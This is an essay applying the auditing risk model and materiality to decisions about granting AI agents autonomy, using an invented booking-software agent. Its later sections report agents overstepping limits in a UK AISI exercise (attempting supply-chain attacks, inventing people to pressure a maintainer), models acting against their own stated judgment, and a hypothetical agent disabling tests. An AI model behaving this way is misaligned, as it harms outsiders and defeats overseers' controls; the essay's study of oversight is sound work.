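# How much assurance to demand before giving AI agents more autonomy

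## The decision and the audit risk model

An AI agent is a computer program, usually built around a large language model, that carries out tasks by acting on other systems, for example by running commands, editing files, sending messages or placing orders. Organisations that use agents often start by having a person approve each action that could do damage, and later consider letting the agent take some of those actions alone. An autonomy step is a change that defines which actions the agent may take without human approval, on which systems, and for how long. Whoever grants the step must decide beforehand how much evidence of safety is enough. Financial auditors face a similar question when they decide how much checking justifies an opinion on a company's accounts, and they use the audit risk model to answer it.

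### What an autonomy step decides

*AI-GRACE* (2026), a framework for organisations that deploy agents, includes a scale of authority. At the level "act with approval", a person must explicitly approve every consequential external action. At the next level, "bounded autonomous", the agent carries out a defined class of these actions without individual approval and turns to a person only at set boundaries. Whoever moves an agent up to this level therefore approves many future actions at once, before any of them has been proposed. A person who could previously have refused a proposal to delete the wrong database no longer sees it, so protection has to come from the agent's own reliability and the automatic safeguards around it.

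Anthropic took a step of this sort with Claude Code, its coding agent, which used to ask for approval by default before it ran commands or modified files. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the company announced that from 14 August 2026 new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans would run in "auto mode", where a classifier (a model that screens the agent's actions) takes over much of the role of the approval prompts. The mode stayed optional on enterprise plans for the time being so that administrators, who face the decision discussed here, could review the change.

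Keeping the approvals also has a drawback. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who click "approve" all day stop paying close attention to what they approve. The Decoder, reporting on Anthropic's usage data, found that new users approve about 20% of sessions automatically from start to finish, and that experienced users grant more autonomy. A prompt that nobody reads offers little protection, so the agent acting alone should be compared with the agent under the supervision it actually gets.

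There is little dispute about the general principle. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that developers and deployers may relax approval requirements once agents demonstrate reliability, so that autonomy is "earned rather than granted by default". *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), which describes a system for running scientific workflows, applies the same rule. The system's agents may read anything and edit files in the user's workflow and data directories without asking, but a person approves every job submission and every write elsewhere. Before letting an agent resubmit a repaired job unattended, its developers would want evidence that it can do so reliably without human correction.

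One proposed threshold for how much evidence is enough is that a type of action can go unsupervised once people approve about 95% of the agent's proposals unchanged. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a review of engineering practice, traces this figure to a single practitioner article and calls it "stated, not measured". The approval rate is also a poor measure of safety, because tired approvers push it up and it gives a misspelt comment the same weight as a wiped disk. Banking has a mature discipline for managing risk from statistical models, but an organisation can't simply borrow a rule from it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out that the 2026 revision of the US guidance for banks excludes generative and agentic AI.

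### How sure, and of what

Nobody can answer the question "Is it safe?" as it stands. A few hundred trial runs without an error are equally consistent with an agent that never errs and one that errs once in several thousand actions. More runs narrow the range of plausible error rates but don't eliminate the uncertainty. The answer also depends on what the agent is allowed to do. Enough evidence to let it rename files may be far too little to let it pay invoices.

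The decision-maker does better to ask what claim she must be sure of, and how sure she must be. The claim is one that someone could in principle show to be false. An example is that, with these permissions and safeguards, the agent will commit serious faults no more often than the tolerable rate. A serious fault is an agent action harmful enough to count against the limit she has set, and the tolerable rate is the highest frequency of such faults she will accept. Setting those two limits takes separate work. How sure she must be is the level of assurance she needs, where assurance means justified confidence in a stated claim, given by someone who has examined evidence for it.

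Assurance describes how much confidence a conclusion warrants, whether the conclusion is favorable or not. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of leading AI companies, points out that an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor. Assurance is also different from permission. In *AI-GRACE*, deployment needs three things: technical support; permission under law, contract and policy; and an accountable decision that accepts the remaining risk. None of these establishes the others. An assessor's report informs the decision, but somebody still has to make it and answer for it.

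### Limited and reasonable assurance

Auditors give assurance at two standard levels. The definitions most relevant to agents are in the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), because it covers subjects other than past financial information, such as sustainability reports or compliance with a law.

For reasonable assurance, the practitioner gathers enough evidence to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, then gives a positive opinion that the information is prepared, in all material respects, according to the criteria. For limited assurance, the practitioner accepts a greater risk and does less work. The conclusion is then worded negatively, stating that, on the procedures performed, nothing came to the practitioner's attention to suggest that the information is materially wrong. IAASB's *ISSA 5000 Sustainability Assurance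 Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) explains that an audit of a company's accounts gives reasonable assurance, while a review, which is a lighter engagement, gives limited assurance.

A practitioner giving limited assurance may examine fewer items than one giving reasonable assurance, rely on interviews and broad comparisons of figures, and do little or no testing of controls. For an AI agent, this might mean reading the vendor's test results, questioning the team that runs the agent, and scanning its logs for odd trends. An assessor giving reasonable assurance would run her own tests and try to get past the safeguards.

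The negative wording needs careful reading, because a practitioner who hardly looked could also truthfully say "nothing came to our attention". IAASB requires limited assurance to be meaningful, which means likely to raise users' confidence to a degree "clearly more than inconsequential". Limited assurance can therefore range from just above that low minimum to just below reasonable assurance. Because the range is so wide, the practitioner's report has to summarise the procedures performed, and a decision-maker who receives a limited-assurance report on an agent should read that summary before the conclusion.

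Neither grade of assurance comes with a percentage, and the IAASB says the level of assurance does not ordinarily lend itself to quantification. It does say that people need more assurance when a wrong conclusion would have worse consequences for them, and that in some cases only reasonable assurance will be meaningful to them. Even reasonable assurance is less than certainty, because practitioners test selectively, controls have limits, and most evidence is persuasive but not conclusive.

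### The audit risk model

IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 200* (2023), the Irish edition of ISA 200, requires an auditor to obtain reasonable assurance that a company's financial statements as a whole are free from material misstatement. A misstatement is a difference between what the statements report and what the accounting rules require. It is material if one could reasonably expect it, alone or added to others, to influence the economic decisions of people who use the statements. Materiality is the size above which an error matters to those who rely on the result. Audit risk is the risk that the auditor gives an inappropriate opinion when the statements contain a material misstatement.

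The model splits that risk into three parts. *AS 1101*, the current standard from the PCAOB, the US regulator for audits of listed companies, defines them in much the same words as ISA 200.

- **Inherent risk** is the susceptibility of an item in the accounts to a material misstatement before anyone takes the company's controls into account. PCAOB's *Audit Risk and Materiality in Conducting an Audit*, the text of an older US standard, has a good example: cash is more susceptible to theft than an inventory of coal.
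- **Control risk** is the risk that the company's own controls, such as a second signature on payments, will not prevent or detect the misstatement in time.
- **Detection risk** is the risk that the auditor's procedures will miss a misstatement that exists.

In its usual textbook form the model multiplies them:

AR = IR × CR × DR

The model multiplies the risks because a misstatement must arise, get past the company's controls and then get past the auditor to reach the published accounts. ISA 200 and AS 1101 describe audit risk as a function of its component risks but don't print the formula. An appendix to the PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the US standard on audit sampling, shows the multiplication and splits detection risk into two parts, one for detailed tests of individual items and one for the auditor's other tests.

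Figures from that standard make a small example. An auditor examines an account of $1 million and can tolerate misstatements of up to $50,000 in it. She accepts an audit risk of 5%. She sets inherent risk at its maximum, 100%, and judges that the company's controls would catch a misstatement of that size about half the time, which makes control risk 50%. The detection risk she can accept follows by division:

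DR = AR ÷ (IR × CR) = 0.05 ÷ (1.00 × 0.50) = 0.10

Her tests must therefore have at least a 90% chance of exposing a misstatement of $50,000, if there is one. With audit risk and inherent risk held where they are, her view of the controls determines how hard she has to look:

| Control risk | Detection risk she can accept |
| --- | --- |
| 100% (no reliance on controls) | 5% |
| 50% | 10% |
| 30% | about 17% |
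| 10% | 50% |

Inherent risk and control risk belong to the company and exist whether or not it is audited. The auditor can only assess them. If she finds the controls worse than she thought, she must raise her estimate of control risk and test more to keep audit risk at 5%. She sets only detection risk, through the kind, timing and number of her tests. The kind matters as much as the number. The PCAOB gives the example of an auditor who asks customers to confirm the debts recorded on a company's books. She will never find a debt that the company failed to record, however many customers she writes to.

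Taken literally, the arithmetic can also imply that the auditor does not need to test at all. If inherent risk is 50% and control risk is 10%, their product already meets a 5% target for audit risk, so the acceptable detection risk is 100%. According to the PCAOB, the older US standard did not let an auditor rely so completely on her assessments of inherent and control risk that she skipped her own tests of accounts where material misstatements could exist. A decision-maker who thinks well of both an agent and its monitoring software would be wise to keep the same rule.

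### Origin and purpose

Two statements from the American accountancy institute, the AICPA, made the formula prominent in the early 1980s. *An Analysis of the Audit Framework Focusing on Inherent Risk* (Leslie, 1984) traced the equation in the first, SAS 39, to an earlier text, SAP 54. SAS 39 fixed inherent risk at one, on the ground that it was hard and costly to quantify, so the product depended only on the controls and the auditor's two kinds of test. The second statement, SAS 47, which Konrath's *Audit Risk Assessment* dates to 1983, made inherent risk a full factor and renamed "ultimate risk" as "audit risk".

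Leslie, who worked at the accounting firm Clarkson Gordon, thought the new factor dangerous. The product gives the chance, before the work starts, that a material error will arise and go undetected. Someone reading a clean opinion wants to know how likely a material error is given that neither the controls nor the auditor found one. In one of his illustrations, inherent risk is 75% and the product is 2.25%, but 8.3% of the cases in which nobody found an error contain a material one. With inherent risk at 90%, the two figures are 2.7% and 21%. The gap almost disappears when inherent risk is low. Defenders could answer that the formula was meant only for planning, but Leslie argued that a planning model should agree with the one the auditor uses to judge the finished evidence. His argument seems right, and it matters for agents because they may well start with a high inherent risk.

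Standard-setters present the formula only as a planning aid. The PCAOB says the model "is not intended to be a mathematical formula including all factors" that bear on the risks, but that some auditors find it useful when planning. ISA 200 treats the assessment of risk as a matter of professional judgment rather than precise measurement, and IAASA lets auditors express their assessments in words instead of percentages. An audit risk of 5% is therefore a tool for working out how much testing to do, given what the auditor already believes, rather than a forecast that one audit in twenty will go wrong. Leslie remarked that the 5% figure in SAS 39 was apparently only an illustration, but that it seemed to have become a standard anyway.

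### The model applied to an agent

The IAASB's *ISAE 3000* applies the three risks beyond accounting, to assurance engagements in general, but notes that not every component will be present or significant in each one. Each risk needs its own definition for AI agents.

| Term | In a financial audit | For an agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Materiality | The size above which a misstatement could sway users of the accounts | The size of harm above which a fault matters to those who rely on the result |
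| Unacceptable error | A material misstatement | Serious faults more frequent than the tolerable rate |
| Inherent risk | The susceptibility of an item to material misstatement, before controls | The chance that the agent's rate of serious faults would exceed the tolerable rate if there were no safeguards |
| Control risk | The chance that the company's controls miss the misstatement | The chance that the safeguards fail to bring that rate back below the tolerable rate |
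| Detection risk | The chance that the auditor's procedures miss it | The chance that the assessor's own tests miss a fault rate that is too high |
| Audit risk | The chance of an inappropriate opinion on misstated accounts | The chance that the rate is too high and the assessor still gives approval |

For an agent, the "error" in the audit risk model is a rate of serious faults. Control risk is the chance that this rate exceeds the tolerable limit with the monitor in place, so it depends on how bad the agent might be as well as on how good the monitor is. Suppose a monitor stops nine serious faults in ten. If the unguarded agent commits serious faults at five times the tolerable rate, the monitor brings the rate down to half the limit. If the unguarded agent commits them at twenty times the tolerable rate, the same monitor leaves the rate at twice the limit. Control risk is therefore different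 from the 10% chance that the monitor misses a single fault. Detection risk is the chance that an assessor who tests the whole arrangement wrongly concludes that it is good enough, not the chance that the monitor overlooks one bad command.

Giving an agent more autonomy also removes a control, the person who used to approve each action, so control risk must describe the safeguards that remain. A spotless record under human approval doesn't show how the agent would perform without it, because people may have been quietly refusing or correcting the worst proposals. *PegasusAI Studio* rightly calls for evidence of reliability without human correction.

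Leslie's point also applies to agents. If the percentages from the accounting example hold for 100 comparable agents, all 100 would exceed the tolerable rate without safeguards. The safeguards bring 50 of them under it, and the assessor's tests catch 45 of the other 50. Audit risk is 5%, but even if her tests never fail a sound agent, she approves 55 agents, and the 5 bad ones make up 9% of them. Audit risk also excludes the chance of wrongly failing a sound agent. That omission does little harm in accounting, because ISA 200 treats the corresponding risk as ordinarily insignificant. But an organisation that turns down a good agent loses whatever the agent would have done for it, and has to weigh that loss separately.

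An organisation deploying an agent has more freedom than an auditor. It can narrow the agent's permissions, which lowers inherent risk, or strengthen the safeguards, which lowers control risk, and it can pay for more testing. The assessor still has to accept the agent and its safeguards as they are, and can change only detection risk.

The analogy with auditing is loose in places. An auditor examines the record of a past period, and the Irish edition of ISA 200 expressly excludes assurance about the company's future viability. A decision to give an agent more autonomy is entirely about what the agent will do next. The IAASB also warns that control risk may be a less useful concept when the engagement is about the effectiveness of a control, and a claim about an agent with its safeguards is partly a claim that the safeguards are effective.

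The result depends mostly on two assumptions, and both need testing before anyone relies on it. One is that the risks can be multiplied. Journal of Accountancy's *Research Summary 2* (2000) reports a standing complaint from researchers and practitioners that multiplying the components suggests they are independent, when many argue that they depend on each other and that ignoring this can bias the estimate of audit risk. With agents, an obvious source of dependence is a common cause, meaning one fact that makes several safeguards or tests fail together, such as a blind spot that the agent shares with the model monitoring it.

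The other assumption is that errors below a threshold can be ignored. An auditor has no duty to find misstatements that are immaterial to the accounts as a whole. Applied to an agent, this means disregarding small faults and accepting serious ones as long as they stay rarer than the tolerable rate. That is reasonable when the harm from each fault is limited and recoverable, but much harder to defend when a single fault could be catastrophic.

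## Defining the autonomy step and the harm that counts

To use the audit risk model on an agent, the decision-maker has to specify what the agent will be allowed to do, which faults count as serious, and how many serious faults are too many. Without all three, an assessor has nothing definite to test.

The example from here on is an invented company that sells booking software to small hotels. An AI agent maintains the software by fixing bugs and updating components, making 10,000 changes a year. A person now approves each change before the agent merges it (adds it to the main version of the code) and deploys it (puts the new version into service for customers). The proposal is to let the agent merge and deploy changes without approval.

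### Writing down the step

Nobody could test a proposal to "let the agent handle routine maintenance", because people will disagree about which changes are routine. *AI-GRACE* provides a more specific template, the "Agent Operating Envelope". It lists the actions an agent may and may not take, the accounts, data and tools it may use, how long the permission lasts, and the conditions for calling in a person or revoking the permission. For the booking company, five items matter most.

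| Item | Too vague to test | Testable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Actions | Handle routine maintenance | Merge and deploy its own bug fixes and component updates, up to 10,000 changes a year |
| Systems | Our software | The code and deployment system of the booking service, with no access to login or payment code |
| Approvals removed | Less oversight | A person's approval of each merge and each deployment |
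| Duration | From now on | 12 months, ending early if the underlying model, its tools or the systems it reaches change |
| Copies | Not stated | One, with no power to start others |

Vague wording also tends to give agents more access than anyone intended. TechInformed reports that six cybersecurity agencies from five countries have jointly warned against giving agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. A limit on which systems an agent can reach is weak if it exists only in the agent's instructions. *AI-GRACE* recommends enforcing important prohibitions independently of the agent's interpretation where feasible, which here means that the agent's credentials should not give it any access to the payment code.

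The line about approvals should specify which kind would be removed, because some matter more than others. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approve 97% of requests for permission to take individual actions, but reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes. A company could drop the first kind of approval and keep the second. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the systems that serve live customers), even with its automatic classifier running. The booking company's proposal involves changes close to these, so it needs to specify exactly which deployments it covers.

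The last two items are easy to forget. Evidence about an agent becomes outdated when its model or tools change, so an open-ended permission would remain in force after the evidence for it no longer applied. The number of copies matters because ten agents with the same fault rate produce ten times as many faults as one, possibly all at once.

### What an autonomy level leaves out

Many organisations describe autonomy with a numbered level. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels by the role that remains for the user:

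1. **Operator.** The user directs the work and calls on the agent for help.
2. **Collaborator.** The user and the agent share the planning and the work.
3. **Consultant.** The agent leads, and asks the user for expertise and preferences.
4. **Approver.** The agent turns to the user only when it is stuck, needs something like a password, or wants a consequential action signed off.
5. **Observer.** The user can watch the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch.

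Others have adopted the scheme, including *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which uses it to sort a company's own agents by risk.

Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design choice, separate from capability. A very capable agent can ask permission before every action, and a weak one can run unsupervised on a simple task. By contrast, *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, describes a scale in which autonomy rises with capability.

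*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) rates AI agents at the oil company ExxonMobil on two five-point scales, one for what an agent can do and one for what it may do. One system finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It could run whole workflows unsupervised, but the company sets its permission one level lower because a badly run repair job can corrupt other data downstream. A second system reads field reports for engineers. It could carry out tasks, but the company lets it only advise because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment is down the well.

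A level is still a poor description of a step. The booking company's proposal would move its agent differently on four recent scales:

| Scale | A person approves every change | The agent merges and deploys alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Feng and colleagues | Level 4 | Level 4 if the agent still asks for help when stuck, level 5 if it cannot |
| Zheng and colleagues | A3 | A3 if people still supervise and can undo its changes, otherwise A4 |
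| *AI-GRACE* | Level 2 | Level 3 |
| *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) | A2 | A3 |

On the first two scales, the company could remove 10,000 approvals a year without changing the level. The same label can also mean different things on different scales, since "A3" covers supervised work in one scheme and autonomous execution within limits in another. Levels can also exaggerate differences in risk. Feng and colleagues point out that if a level 4 agent needs only a simple approval to do something harmful, its risk is similar to that of a level 5 agent.

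The largest omission is what the agent can reach and whether anyone can undo what it does there. IMDA, the Singapore authority that publishes a governance framework for agents, lists the scope of an agent's actions and their reversibility as risk factors alongside its level of autonomy. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, therefore add a second scale for reach. It runs from reasoning over supplied text, through read-only access and writes that are easy to reverse, up to writes that are hard to reverse, such as payments. They observe that an action's reversibility doesn't depend on who authorised it. For example, an engineer can undo a bad merge in minutes, but once the company has deployed it, the faulty version may have cancelled reservations, and restoring the old code won't bring them back.

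So the level is useful as shorthand in conversation, but the written step should take precedence. *AI-GRACE* treats its own levels the same way. Feng and colleagues propose certificates that would cap an agent's level. Each certificate would apply only to a stated model, set of tools and environment, which are much the same details that the written step records. The developer would have to renew the certificate when any of these changed.

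### How auditors set materiality

Once the autonomy step is defined, the decision-maker needs a limit on harm. Auditors set theirs by choosing a benchmark and taking a percentage of it. FRC's *ISA (UK) 320 (Revised June 2016) (Updated September 2025)* (2025), the British edition of the international standard on materiality, gives the example of 5% of pre-tax profit for a manufacturer, or 1% of total revenue or expenses for a not-for-profit body. If profit varies a lot from year to year, the auditor may choose a steadier benchmark, such as revenue. Both choices require judgment, and higher or lower percentages may be appropriate. IAASB's *International Standard on Auditing 320 Materiality in Planning and Performing an Audit* (2010) gives the same examples. The board intends to start revising that standard in 2027, according to its *Summary Work Plan 2024 2027* (2026).

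For a manufacturer with a pre-tax profit of $10 million, 5% gives a materiality of $500,000. The auditor plans her tests around a lower threshold, perhaps $350,000, which the international standard calls performance materiality. A search aimed only at $500,000 errors would miss a dozen $50,000 errors that together exceed materiality. The gap also leaves room for errors that nobody finds or corrects. PCAOB's *Auditing Standard No. 11* (2010), since renumbered AS 2105, requires American auditors to set a similar threshold, called tolerable misstatement. Both standards also require a lower threshold for particular items where a smaller error could influence the reader, such as the company's dealings with its own directors.

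SEC's *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999), a statement of views by staff of the US securities regulator, describes a company whose management and auditor conclude that errors overstating net income by 4% are immaterial because they fall below 5%. The staff accept the 5% threshold as a first step but reject this conclusion, writing that measuring an error's size "is only the beginning of an analysis of materiality". A small error may be material if it turns a loss into a profit, hides a failure to meet analysts' forecasts, makes the company appear to comply with a regulation or loan agreement, triggers a manager's bonus, or conceals an unlawful transaction. The staff also warn against assuming that a small intentional error is immaterial. A manager who deliberately misstates the figures presumably thinks that investors will care about the difference.

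Thomson Reuters' *No need to change SEC guidance on materiality* (2024) reports that experts who discussed the bulletin in its 25th year saw no need to change it. The SEC staff did not offer it as definitive guidance on materiality in other contexts (Federal Register, 1999), so applying it to agents is an analogy. The analogy seems a good one, because the circumstances of an agent's fault can matter more than the damage it does. Suppose the maintenance agent switches off a failing test so that its change will go through. This may do no immediate damage, but it leaves one fewer safeguard against the next bad change. The same is true if the agent deletes a log entry or grants itself a permission. It is hard to establish whether the agent "intended" any of this, but the company can avoid the question by counting every such act as serious.

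The SEC staff also address netting, where one error offsets another. If a company materially overstates its revenue, an equal overstatement of expenses doesn't fix the problem, even though the profit figure is correct. Similarly, an agent's good work shouldn't cancel its serious faults. The decision-maker can count nine thousand excellent changes in the agent's favor when she decides whether to grant the step, but they don't reduce the number of faults.

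### From a loss budget to a tolerable rate

The booking company counts a fault as serious if it causes at least $5,000 in damage. It also counts any fault that exposes personal data, breaks the law or a contract, or disables a safeguard, whatever the cost. Based on past incidents, a serious fault costs $20,000 on average.

The company could stand to lose $250,000 a year to the agent's mistakes, which it expects to recover in reviewers' time. It holds back $50,000 of this for faults too small to count and for damage that nobody traces to the agent, much as an auditor keeps a margin below materiality. The margin is needed, since a hundred faults of $500 each would use it up without one of them counting as serious. That leaves $200,000 a year that the company will bear from serious faults, which is enough for 10 of them:

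Tolerable rate = yearly loss accepted ÷ (average cost of a serious fault × changes per year)

= $200,000 ÷ ($20,000 × 10,000) = 0.001, or 1 in 1,000

The tolerable rate depends on the volume of work. If the agent made 20,000 changes a year, the same $200,000 would still cover only 10 serious faults, so the tolerable rate would fall to 1 in 2,000. The written step therefore caps the number of changes.

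The company's limit is one serious fault per 1,000 changes, with each change counted from the first edit to the working deployment. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) instead analysed nearly a million tool calls, the single operations (such as running a command) that make up an agent's work. Only 0.8% of them appeared to be irreversible. A group of calls that deployed bug fixes and patches to live web applications scored 3.6 for risk on a scale from 1 to 10. These figures are mildly reassuring, but the researchers had to judge each call without seeing how calls combined into longer tasks. If one software change took 30 calls, a limit of one serious fault per 1,000 calls would allow 300 faults in 10,000 changes, at a cost of $6 million.

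The $200,000 is a long-run average, and individual years will differ. If faults occur independently, an agent whose true rate is exactly 1 in 1,000 will commit more than 10 faults in about four years out of ten, and more than 15 in about one year out of twenty. A company that could not survive a year in which faults cost $300,000 should set a stricter limit. Individual faults can also cost far more than the $20,000 average. For example, the average is still $20,000 if ninety-nine faults cost $10,000 each and one costs $1.01 million. A tolerable rate based on average cost is therefore inadequate where a single fault could be ruinous.

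A company with several agents has to divide its loss budget among them. The PCAOB's standard similarly requires a group with many locations to set the tolerable misstatement at each one below the materiality level for the whole group. If the booking company ran five agents and allowed each $200,000 in losses, it would have accepted a total of $1 million, perhaps without anyone having decided to.

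### Whose losses count

An auditor sets the threshold with the users of the accounts in mind, mainly investors and lenders. The FRC standard lets the auditor assume that these users know something about business, study the accounts with reasonable diligence, and understand that auditors work to a level of materiality. The auditor considers the needs they share and disregards how an error might affect any particular user.

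Very little of this applies to the people exposed to an agent. A hotel guest whose reservation vanishes hasn't read an assurance report and probably doesn't know that the agent exists. He can't estimate the risk or avoid it by selling shares. A limit based on a percentage of the company's profit would be arbitrary for him, because it would let a more profitable company do more damage to its customers' guests. Even in auditing, the threshold depends on who uses the accounts. For public bodies, the standard has auditors consider the needs of legislators and the public, who may use the accounts for non-economic decisions.

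A company can easily leave outsiders out when it adds up harm, because its books record only its own costs. The scale Anthropic used to grade harm in coding sessions illustrates this. It runs from 0, for an easily reversed change to a local file, through 7, for damage such as deleting rows from a live database, to 10, for irreversible harm to a whole company, such as leaking all its source code. The scale suited a comparison of two ways of supervising a coding agent, but its examples measure damage to the business that uses the agent. Deleted rows may matter a good deal more to the people they describe than to that business.

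In the running example, the $20,000 per serious fault includes what hotels and guests lose, which the company has agreed to reimburse. If the company had counted only its own repair bills, at $8,000 per fault, the same $200,000 budget would have allowed 25 serious faults a year, or 1 in 400. Total harm would have been $500,000, with hotels and guests bearing $300,000 of it. The assessor could have tested the agent faultlessly against that limit and still approved a level of harm that hotels and guests would never have accepted.

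Averages can also hide severe harm to one outsider. A fault that costs 2,000 guests $10 each and one that costs a family-run hotel the income from its busiest weekend may both total $20,000. A company deploying an agent has no good reason to disregard the individual user, as auditors may. It can borrow the auditors' practice of setting lower thresholds for sensitive items, and set a separate, stricter limit for faults that fall heavily on one customer or cause harm that money doesn't repair, such as exposing a guest's movements. If it can't state a limit it would be willing to show the hotels, it should probably exclude the actions that cause such harm from the autonomy step.

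### Fixing the limit before the results

The company has to write all this down before anyone tests the agent. Suppose an assessor examines 3,000 changes and finds 6 serious faults. That is 1 in 500, twice the tolerable rate. A manager who wants the step to go ahead might argue that 1 in 400 would have been acceptable all along. Or he might review the 6 faults and conclude that 4 of them weren't serious, which leaves 2 in 3,000, or 1 in 1,500, well within the limit. The second move is harder to spot because the official limit hasn't changed.

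Limits sometimes need to change, and auditing has a usable test for when. Under the FRC's standard, an auditor must revise materiality if she learns something that would have led her to choose a different amount at the start. She must document the original figure, the factors behind it and any revision. If she lowers the figure, she must also reconsider whether her planned tests are still enough. By the same test, a company should revise an agent's limit if it discovers that a serious fault really costs $40,000, which halves the tolerable rate to 1 in 2,000. The agent's score is not a reason to revise the limit, because how often the agent fails doesn't affect how much failure the company and its customers can tolerate.

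Reclassified faults need a different precaution because every definition leaves borderline cases. The company can give those cases to someone who doesn't know the running total or how close the agent is to its limit, and record the reason for each decision.

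## Assessing the agent and its safeguards

The booking company has set its limit at one serious fault per 1,000 changes. Before anyone can work out how much testing to do, an assessor has to estimate the inherent risk, which is the chance that the agent would exceed that limit without safeguards, and the control risk, which is the chance that the safeguards would fail to bring it back within the limit if it did. Auditors assess the two separately, which helps to keep a good opinion of the controls from biasing their estimate of the inherent risk.

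### The spectrum of inherent risk

ISA 315 (Revised 2019), the international standard on identifying risks in a company's accounts, places each risk on a "spectrum of inherent risk" according to how likely a misstatement is and how large it could be, before considering the company's controls. Rent under a fixed contract is near the lower end, while an estimate of the cost of settling a lawsuit is much higher because the facts are in dispute and the managers making the estimate may prefer a low figure. The standard lists five factors that raise inherent risk: complexity, subjectivity, change, uncertainty, and susceptibility to management bias or fraud. Risks close to the upper end, which can include unlikely misstatements that would be enormous, count as "significant" and require extra work from the auditor.

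The company has already accounted for the size of the harm by defining a serious fault. To assess the agent, it still has to estimate the chance that the agent, without safeguards, would commit such faults in more than 1 in 1,000 changes. That chance depends on what the agent can do, what its permissions let it access, and how readily it oversteps its instructions.

### Capability and reach

Greater capability can raise or lower inherent risk. A more capable agent makes fewer careless mistakes, but it also finds more ways around obstacles, including ways its operator never intended. In its April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic described the model as apparently the best-aligned it had released, meaning that its behaviour best matched what its developer intended. Anthropic also warned that the model was more capable than any predecessor, that people used it more autonomously,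 and that its skill in software and cybersecurity made it better at working around restrictions. A developer's assurance that a new version behaves better is therefore not enough to lower the estimate of inherent risk.

The kind of work matters too. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, studied agents in use inside leading AI companies in early 2026. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), the agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, provided that progress was easy to verify. They did much worse at tasks that needed strategic judgment. Software maintenance involves both kinds of work. A test suite shows within minutes whether a fix works, but it may be weeks before anyone notices that a change to the calendar code drops bookings made across a leap day.

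What an agent can access and change determines how much damage a given mistake can do. The booking agent is barred from login and payment code, but it can change the live service.

An assessor can easily count a permission limit twice. If she lowers inherent risk because the agent can't touch payment code, she shouldn't also lower control risk for the credentials that keep it out. She can count the limit under either risk, as long as she counts it only once. Until somebody has checked that the limit works, she should assess the agent as though it could reach the payment code.

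### Evidence that agents overstep

In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published its *Incident Report* on an exercise in which agents had to break into a simulated network and retrieve a protected piece of data. AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. In 10 runs, the agent went beyond the exercise and acted against real people or organisations on the live internet, for a total of 19 such actions. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, as the company's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms. In the worst case, the agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

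Nine runs in 43 is 21%, but the booking company can't use that as an estimate for its own agent. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed, although it also overstepped in runs without that mistake. The runs also weren't independent, because one agent left accounts and messages online that later agents found and used. The underlying rate is therefore less certain than the plausible range of 11% to 35% that 43 independent runs would give. Nor does a rate per hacking exercise translate into a rate per software change. The incident does show that a current model may deceive strangers to finish a task without being told to, but AISI says it can't yet tell how likely this is in other settings.

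*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the behaviour was a fluke by placing eight models in 100 simulated scenarios of the same general kind. The researchers counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, and read its reasoning to see why it stopped when it did.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason it gave for stopping short |
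| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

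The last two models have the same score, but the score is less reassuring for GPT-5.5, which mostly stopped because it expected the attack to be difficult. The table also shows that one version's record is a poor guide to how the next will behave. The rate fell from 60% to 0.3% between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1, although the newer model was also more likely to suspect a test of its alignment. Among OpenAI's models, the rate rose with each release, and UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports the same trend. These swings are a reason for the booking company's written step to include its clause ending the permission when the underlying model changes.

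Järviniemi and colleagues also compared what Mythos 5 said with what it did. They returned it to the point just before the attack and added more and more information showing that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With enough of this information, the model usually said, when asked separately, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but it went on with the attack in every sample. When the researchers also told it explicitly not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Most of the other models they tested showed some gap between answers and actions. An agent's answers about what it would do are weak evidence of how it will act, although they are easy to get and an assessor giving limited assurance might be tempted to rely on them.

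While scanning records of past evaluations, Anthropic found four cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outsiders' systems. It then recreated the most worrying one in simulation. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 about 30% of the time. In the AISI scenarios, Opus 5 scored 1% and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.3%, about a hundredth of its rate in Anthropic's simulation. The results could both be right, because the two teams counted different actions in different scenarios. Overstepping rates depend on the situation, so a model has no general rate that can be applied to hotel software.

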